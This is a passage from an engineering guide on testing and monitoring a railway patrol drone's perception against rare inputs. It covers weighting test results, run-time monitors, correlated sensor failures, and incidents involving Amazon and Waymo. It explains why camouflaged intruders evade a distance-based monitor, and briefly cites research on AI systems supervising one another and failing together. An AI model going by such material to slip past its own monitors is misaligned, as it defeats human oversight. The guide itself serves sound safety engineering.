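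The two approaches are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Wiesbrock shows that engineers can reweight combinatorial test results afterwards if they have a model of how often each kind of situation occurs and have tested every kind with a noticeable probability. Engineers could sensibly use combinations to find the weak conditions, then stage enough encounters in each to measure its detection rate, and apply the weights last. They could then correct a weight later without repeating the flights.

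### When a weight is only known within a range

The camouflaged share is the weight in the example with the least evidence behind it. Call it *w*, and let the other two conditions keep their proportions. The average detection rate is then

*average = 0.967 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w*

and the expected loss per encounter, with a camouflaged miss still costing 100, is

*expected loss = 0.033 × (1 − w) + 80 × w*

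| Camouflaged share | Average detection rate | Expected loss | Part due to camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.6% | 0.11 | 71% |
| 1% | 95.9% | 0.83 | 96% |
| 10% | 89.0% | 8.03 | 99.6% |

Over this range, the average changes by less than 8 points while the expected loss grows about 70 times. A maker who reports only the average can truthfully say that the uncertainty between 0.1 and 1 per cent hardly matters, even though it makes a large difference to the railway's losses.

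The engineer should report the results for both ends of the range, 0.1 and 10 per cent, because there is more than one way to choose a middle value and the evidence does not favour either of the two below. The arithmetic midpoint is a share of about 5 per cent, which gives an average of 92.8 per cent. The geometric midpoint, which is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end, is a share of 1 per cent, which gives an average of 95.9 per cent.

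The upper and lower limits on *w* need evidence too, and the four past incidents behind the architect's table provide very little. Even if *w* were as high as 53 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that four incidents included no camouflaged drone, so the average could be anywhere from 56 to 97 per cent. An upper limit of 10 per cent on *w* is expert opinion, and the report should describe it that way.

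To find the lowest possible average when several weights are uncertain, the engineer sets every weight to its lower limit, then gives as much of the remainder as possible to the condition with the worst detection rate, then to the next worst, until the weights add up to 100 per cent. Suppose ordinary encounters make up 80 to 95 per cent, low contrast 5 to 19 per cent and camouflage 0.01 to 2 per cent. The lowest average is 94.1 per cent, with weights of 80, 18 and 2 per cent. Starting with the best detection rate instead gives the highest average, 97.3 per cent.

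The railway often has a particular decision to make, and it can then calculate what share of intruders would have to be camouflaged to change that decision. If the contract requires an average of 95 per cent, the drone meets it as long as fewer than 2.2 per cent of intruders are camouflaged. A thermal camera might halve the camouflaged misses but add 0.2 ordinary misses per encounter. It would reduce total misses once the share exceeds 0.5 per cent. The security officer may find it much easier to say whether the share is above or below 0.5 per cent than to give a figure for it.

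The report should also give the sampling error, separately from the range of the weight. With 200 flights, a detection rate of 20 per cent is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way. More flights would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't show how many intruders use paint.

For the patrol drone, the complete entry might read: "The detection rate was 98 per cent in ordinary encounters (400 flights), 85 per cent at low contrast (400) and 20 per cent against matt green and brown paint (200). The average is 89.0 to 96.6 per cent if 0.1 to 10 per cent of intruders are camouflaged. The security officer judged 10 per cent to be the upper limit." A buyer who thinks 20 per cent of intruders are likely to be camouflaged can calculate an average of 81.4 per cent without new flights.

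## Handling what remains and revising the list in service

The railway now knows that the patrol drone misses four out of five camouflaged intruders, and it has to decide what to do about them. For each atypical input on the list, the architect and the railway have four choices:

1. Require the system to cope with the input.
2. Forbid operation where the input may occur.
3. Detect the input during operation and fall back to a safe action.
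4. Accept the risk and record why.

They will often need more than one, because engineers rarely get the first to work completely.

### Coping with an input or avoiding it

The first choice, making the drone cope with the input, is the most attractive for anything an opponent controls, because nobody has to notice when the input occurs. It is also expensive, since engineers need training images, staged flights and a requirement that a tester can check, such as "detect at least 90 per cent of quadcopters in matt green and brown paint, with at most two false alarms per patrol". After retraining they have to repeat the ordinary tests, because a model that has learned to report faint shapes in brambles may also mistake more pigeons for quadcopters. If the paint and the leaves produce nearly the same pixels, retraining will not help, and the railway will need a second sensor.

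Forbidding operation takes less work and is easier to justify. If the drone stays in its dock whenever it snows, nobody needs to know how well it detects intruders in snow. But the operator has to recognise the condition in time, so a ban often has to cover more than the hazard. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, off the state's freeways. Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A ban on freeways is easier to follow and check than a ban on construction zones, which come and go.

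Heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area the next day. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m., after cars had stalled on flooded streets (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). To prevent such stalls, a ban on flooded streets has to take effect before the streets flood.

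A ban can also be temporary. The Department of Defense describes *task-based certification*, in which testers approve an autonomous system only for the tasks it has proved it can do. They can add tasks as evidence accumulates, and adjust the approval when threats or tactics change. Testers might first approve the patrol drone for dry daylight patrols over open track, and later for the wooded section.

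No operator can stop an intruder from using paint, but the railway can change the background by cutting back the brambles or by flying the patrol drone lower, so that more intruders appear against the sky. It could also keep the drone out of the wooded section and post a guard there.

### Falling back or accepting the risk

The third choice requires less of the perception model, because the drone only has to recognise that a dazzled frame is unreliable and do something safe, rather than find the intruder in it.

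Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a fallback of this kind, which the company calls a "safe contingent landing". The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that one MK30 did this in Waco in November 2025, after it clipped an internet cable while taking off from a customer's backyard. Its propellers had some damage, and nobody was hurt.

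Landing is a better fallback for a delivery drone than for a patrol drone, which leaves the track unguarded when it lands. Anyone with a laser could trigger the fallback and then fly in. The patrol drone's fallback therefore has to include calling a guard.

The fourth choice costs nothing at first, and some risk will remain whatever else the railway does. What separates accepting a risk from ignoring it is a record of who accepted it, on what assumptions and until when. Here is an invented example:

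> Until 31 March, the railway accepts that the camera misses about 80 per cent of intruders in matt green and brown paint. A thermal camera will arrive in March, and guards will watch the embankment until then. The railway is assuming that fewer than one intruder in 100 is camouflaged. The security officer and two engineers from outside the project approved this decision. It will be reopened if any railway in the country reports a painted drone.

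The record includes the assumed share because the expected loss rises steeply with it. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a set number of independent experts approve the reasons for decisions about a model's design, with more experts for more critical systems. The use of two outside engineers is based on that suggestion.

The expiry date exists because a small risk grows with time. A fixed "risk appetite" makes certification simpler, but Jin and Lee object that a once-in-a-decade catastrophe is almost guaranteed over a long enough period. If the chance is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 per cent over ten years and 96 per cent over thirty. A railway might reasonably accept such a risk for the three months until a new camera arrives, but not for the life of the line.

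The table shows how the architect might treat the five inputs from the earlier classification.

| Input | Main choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dark quadcopter at dusk | Cope | A few misses, which the railway accepts |
| Dusk, rain and backlight together | Forbid patrols towards a low sun in rain | Gaps in the patrol, which guards cover |
| Snow | Forbid | Snow that starts during a patrol, so the drone must detect it and return |
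| Laser aimed at the camera | Detect and fall back | Unguarded track until a guard arrives |
| Camouflaged drone | Cope, with a second sensor | Intruders that both sensors miss |

### How a run-time monitor scores a frame

To fall back in time, the drone needs a run-time monitor that recognises unfamiliar frames. One common kind measures how far a frame is from the training images:

1. Engineers run the training images through the perception model and record some of the numbers that its inner layers produce. They call these numbers *features*.
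2. They calculate the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of each feature.
3. During a patrol, the monitor takes the same features from every new frame and calculates their distance from the averages.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, the monitor flags the frame.

In its simplest form, with *k* features *x₁* to *x_k*, the score is

*score = √( ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((x_k − μ_k)/σ_k)² )*

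More careful versions also allow for features that rise and fall together.

Suppose for illustration that there are only two features, brightness and texture, though real features seldom have such plain meanings. Brightness averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and texture averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. A laser produces a frame with a brightness of 220 and a texture of 10. Its brightness is 5 standard deviations above average and its texture is 3 below, so the score is √34, or about 5.8.

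The threshold determines how many ordinary frames the monitor flags by mistake. If the two features are independent and follow a bell curve, the share of ordinary frames above a threshold *t* is *e^(−t²/2)*.

| Threshold | Ordinary frames flagged | False flags per minute at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 244 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 20 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.6 |

The monitor flags the laser at all three thresholds. A frame taken through a wet lens might score 3.5, which the monitor would flag at a threshold of 3 but not at 4. Real features don't follow a bell curve exactly, so engineers should set the threshold using ordinary frames not used in the first two steps, then measure how many wet-lens frames the monitor catches.

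Requiring several flagged frames in a row removes most of the isolated false flags, but it doesn't help with something harmless that stays in view. If a builder puts up a bright orange fence beside the track, the monitor may flag every frame that shows it, and the drone will return home on every patrol until somebody adds the fence to the training images.

### Why camouflage gets past the monitor

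If a camouflaged drone flies in front of the embankment, the frame might have a brightness of 110 and a texture of 45, which gives a score of 0.7. About 78 per cent of ordinary frames score higher, so no usable threshold would flag the frame. A white quadcopter under white cloud is similarly hard to catch, because the frame looks like an ordinary empty sky.

The intruder's small size makes this worse. An object 9 pixels across covers about 0.02 per cent of a 640 by 640 pixel frame, so it hardly changes any feature of the whole image. The monitor could score 100 small tiles separately instead, but each tile adds a chance of a false flag. If each tile had a false-flag rate of 1 per cent and the tiles behaved independently, 63 per cent of ordinary frames would contain at least one flagged tile.

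Checking the model's confidence doesn't help either. A monitor can flag an uncertain detection, but when the model misses the intruder altogether there is no detection to check.

A more promising monitor compares sensors. If a radar detects something 80 metres away and the camera detects nothing, the disagreement is a warning even though the camera frame looks ordinary. Birds will cause many of these warnings. The patrol drone could respond by climbing or descending until the object has a different background, which takes a few seconds and lets the patrol continue.

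### Where to put the monitor

A monitor can watch a drone's behaviour as well as its inputs. In the simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, a safety board on each vehicle checks conditions such as the distance to obstacles, the tilt and the battery, and can veto a command. At first, the design relied on the control software to obey the veto. When the researchers corrupted that software, it ignored the veto, and the board prevented no collisions. They then put a separate gate between the control software and the autopilot. With the gate in place, the board prevented every collision caused by corrupted control software or a forged mission.

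The result comes from a simulation, and the researchers say that confirming some properties requires real hardware. The practical advice is still sound, because one crash can stop both the patrol drone's perception model and its monitor if they run on the same computer.

The monitor also has to act early enough. The simulated drones needed about 4 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, so the researchers raised the veto distance from 1.5 to 10 metres for the collision tests. If the patrol drone's monitor waits for two seconds of flagged frames before acting, an intruder flying at 15 metres per second travels another 30 metres.

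### Two sensors that fail together

Engineers have long protected machines against rare failures through *fault tolerance*, which means making sure that one broken part can't cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that snaps so rarely that no test ever shows it. Once the maker has sold enough cars, some cable will snap, but if each wheel has its own independent brake system, the driver can still stop.

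This is one of the few defences that can work against an unforeseen input, since the second sensor may detect the intruder whatever the reason the first one missed it. But it depends on the word "independent". Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of intruders. If their misses are independent, both miss the same intruder in

*0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent*

of encounters. Now suppose that 5 per cent of encounters defeat both sensors. Each sensor still misses 10 per cent overall, so in the remaining 95 per cent of encounters it misses 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3 per cent. If those other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

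*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3 per cent*

That is more than five times as high, although neither sensor has got worse. A third sensor with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 5.0 per cent. The railway would do better to buy a sensor that works in the shared 5 per cent, even if it is less accurate elsewhere.

Two sensors can share a weakness even if neither fails every time. For example, a camera and a thermal camera might each miss 2 per cent of intruders in clear air and 82 per cent in thick fog. If one encounter in ten happens in fog, each sensor misses 10 per cent on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same intruder in 6.8 per cent of encounters, nearly all of them in fog.

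Clymer and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI systems that supervise each other, recommend listing the possible causes of simultaneous failure and showing that each is unlikely. One cause is similar training data, and they suggest training the systems on different data to address it. The patrol drone's two cameras would have this problem if one annotator labelled both sets of images and overlooked the same intruders. Another cause is a shared power supply. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, so engineers should also measure joint misses directly. In 200 staged encounters with both sensors running, engineers would expect about two joint misses if the rate is 1 per cent and ten or eleven if it is 5.3 per cent.

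All these figures assume that the drone reacts when *either* sensor reports an intruder. If it waits for both, it will miss between 15 and 19 per cent of intruders, which is worse than using one sensor alone. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* uses a similarly strict rule that requires radar and a radio receiver to agree within three seconds and a camera then to confirm the target, so the sensor with the narrowest coverage limits what the system can confirm. A fibre-optic drone without a radio signal wouldn't pass the first stage. The strict rule is reasonable before launching an interceptor, where a false alarm could be dangerous. The patrol drone should turn away and call a guard when either sensor reports an intruder, even though this will cause more false alarms.

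### Amazon's altitude readings

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024. The first cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) while preparing to land. The second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. False readings from their lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses, had led the software to register the drones as being on the ground. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

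A software update is well established as a cause, but accounts differ on rain's role. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain, and that documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, blamed the update, which had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The official probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain.

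The failed assumption was that the drone's altitude reading would still be reliable after the update. The drone then stopped its propellers, which is sensible on the ground but disastrous at 217 feet, so the action was safe only if the reading was right.

The previous model had two metal switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground. It was designed to confirm a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a faulty lidar alone could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg that a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches. The older design could also have failed from a single cause, because if mud had jammed both switches, their wrong readings would have overridden the lidar's correct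 one.

Amazon changed the altitude-sensing system, and the Federal Aviation Administration approved the updates in March 2025. The company says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading alone can't cause an accident. It said it paused deliveries from January to April because it had found that dust at its Arizona site could disturb the altitude readings.

### The crane in Arizona

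On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The weather was clear and calm, with visibility of 10 miles, so a table of weather conditions would have classed the flight as entirely typical. The NTSB's factual report on the first drone, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, gives this sequence:

- **05:30:** The mobile crane arrives at the building site.
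- **06:58:** Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction.
- **07:30 to 08:00:** The crane operator raises the crane.
- **09:49:** The first drone, flying at about 200 feet, hits it.

The second drone took off at 09:56, more than seven minutes after the first collision, and hit the crane at about 09:58, according to the NTSB Reports page on that aircraft.

The crew normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That works only if nothing tall goes up between scans. Cranes are common on building sites, and one raised at 08:00 can stand in the flight path for four hours before the next scan. The drones' obstacle detection should have been a backup, but neither factual report explains why it didn't prevent the collisions.

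A second assumption was that the next drone could leave on schedule. The reports don't establish what Amazon's staff knew at 09:56. But the second drone would have stayed on the ground under a rule that no drone takes off on a route until the previous one has reported that it is safely past.

Amazon resumed deliveries after a brief pause. Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* reports that the company's internal review found no fault in the system and that Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The drone may have worked as designed while the inspection schedule left a gap. A pilots' association quoted by FLYING saw two crashes into one obstacle as a sign of a systemic problem.

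### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen this input. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

In some cases, though, a car must first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests during the power cut that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars blocked streets. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold,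 according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The failed assumption was that cars would need help at different times. In an invented example, ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, which is plenty if five arrive. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes, even though each request is still easy to answer.

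The cars' reliance on remote help had become a shared weakness, but it took time to show. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars handled the early stages of the power cut without many problems, and that the remote checks became overloaded as the cut lasted into the evening. The cars might therefore have passed a one-hour test with dark traffic lights.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised to improve its emergency procedures. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, went further and called for federal rules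 requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

Her proposal covers more than power cuts, and the following July suggests why that matters. After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, the city's mayor asked for state standards on major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). "Power cut" is a narrow entry for a list of unusual situations, whereas "many cars need help at once" would also cover an earthquake or a fireworks display. A railway with one remote guard for twenty patrol drones should add an equivalent entry, since a single bank of fog could make all twenty call for help at the same time.

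### Estimating what is still unlisted

The patrol drone's logs can give the railway a rough idea of how often something unlisted will turn up. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of input that have occurred exactly once:

*chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all encounters*

Suppose reviewers have sorted 5,000 encounters with flying objects into kinds, and 12 kinds, such as a party balloon and a paraglider, have occurred only once each. The estimated share of future encounters that will involve a new kind is 12 ÷ 5,000, or 0.24 per cent. The railway should therefore expect about 12 of the next 5,000 encounters to involve kinds that weren't in the first 5,000.

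If you remove one encounter from the log, its kind will be missing from the other 4,999 only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 12 encounters. So 0.24 per cent of the logged encounters were new compared with the rest, and the next encounter should have about the same chance of being new.

That last step assumes that the future resembles the past. It fails if the drone moves to another line or if intruders change their methods. The estimate has other weaknesses too:

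- It depends on how finely the reviewers sort. If they split "bird" into species and five species turn up once each, the estimate rises to 0.34 per cent.
- It covers only what somebody recorded. A camouflaged drone that nobody noticed isn't in the log, so it can't count as a kind seen once.
- It doesn't measure harm. The next new kind could be a kite or an armed drone.
- Twelve is a small number, and chance alone could easily move it by three or four.

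The estimate is most useful as a trend. If the reviewers keep the same categories, it should fall as the log grows, and a rise probably means that something on the line has changed.

### When to reopen the list

A near miss for the patrol drone might be an intruder that it detected at 61 metres when it needed 60. Reviewers can study that case over the following week. An unexplained crash needs a faster response because another can follow within minutes. Amazon's second drone crashed four minutes after the first in Oregon, and nine minutes after the first in Arizona. The operator should ground every drone on the route before looking for the cause. Jin and Lee also want engineers to cause small failures on purpose, in simulation or in limited trials, and learn from them, so that the first example of a problem doesn't have to be an accident.

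Engineers should review the list when a system moves to a new site or its fleet grows. Amazon discovered its dust problem only after it began flying in the Arizona desert, and Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests when it had fewer cars. Clymer and colleagues recommend *staged deployment*, which means changing the conditions in small steps and watching whether errors increase. The railway could begin with one drone on a short section of the new line. This works for failures that gradually become more frequent, but they warn that simultaneous failures can come without earlier signs.

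A software update can break something that worked before, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as test the new feature. If they retrain the perception model, its features change, and they have to recalculate the monitor's averages and threshold. Installing an update on every drone on the same night gives the whole fleet any fault in it, so one drone should fly with it for a few weeks first.

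**A new tactic.** The railway may hear about a new kind of intruder from another railway, or from a war, as with fibre-optic drones, long before one appears on its own line. It should then stage the tactic and measure the detection rate before an incident occurs. To find tactics that already evade the patrol drone, somebody has to compare its logs with what guards, train drivers and neighbours have seen. If a driver reports a drone over the embankment at 14:10 and the patrol drone passed there then without raising an alarm, the architect has a new entry to investigate.
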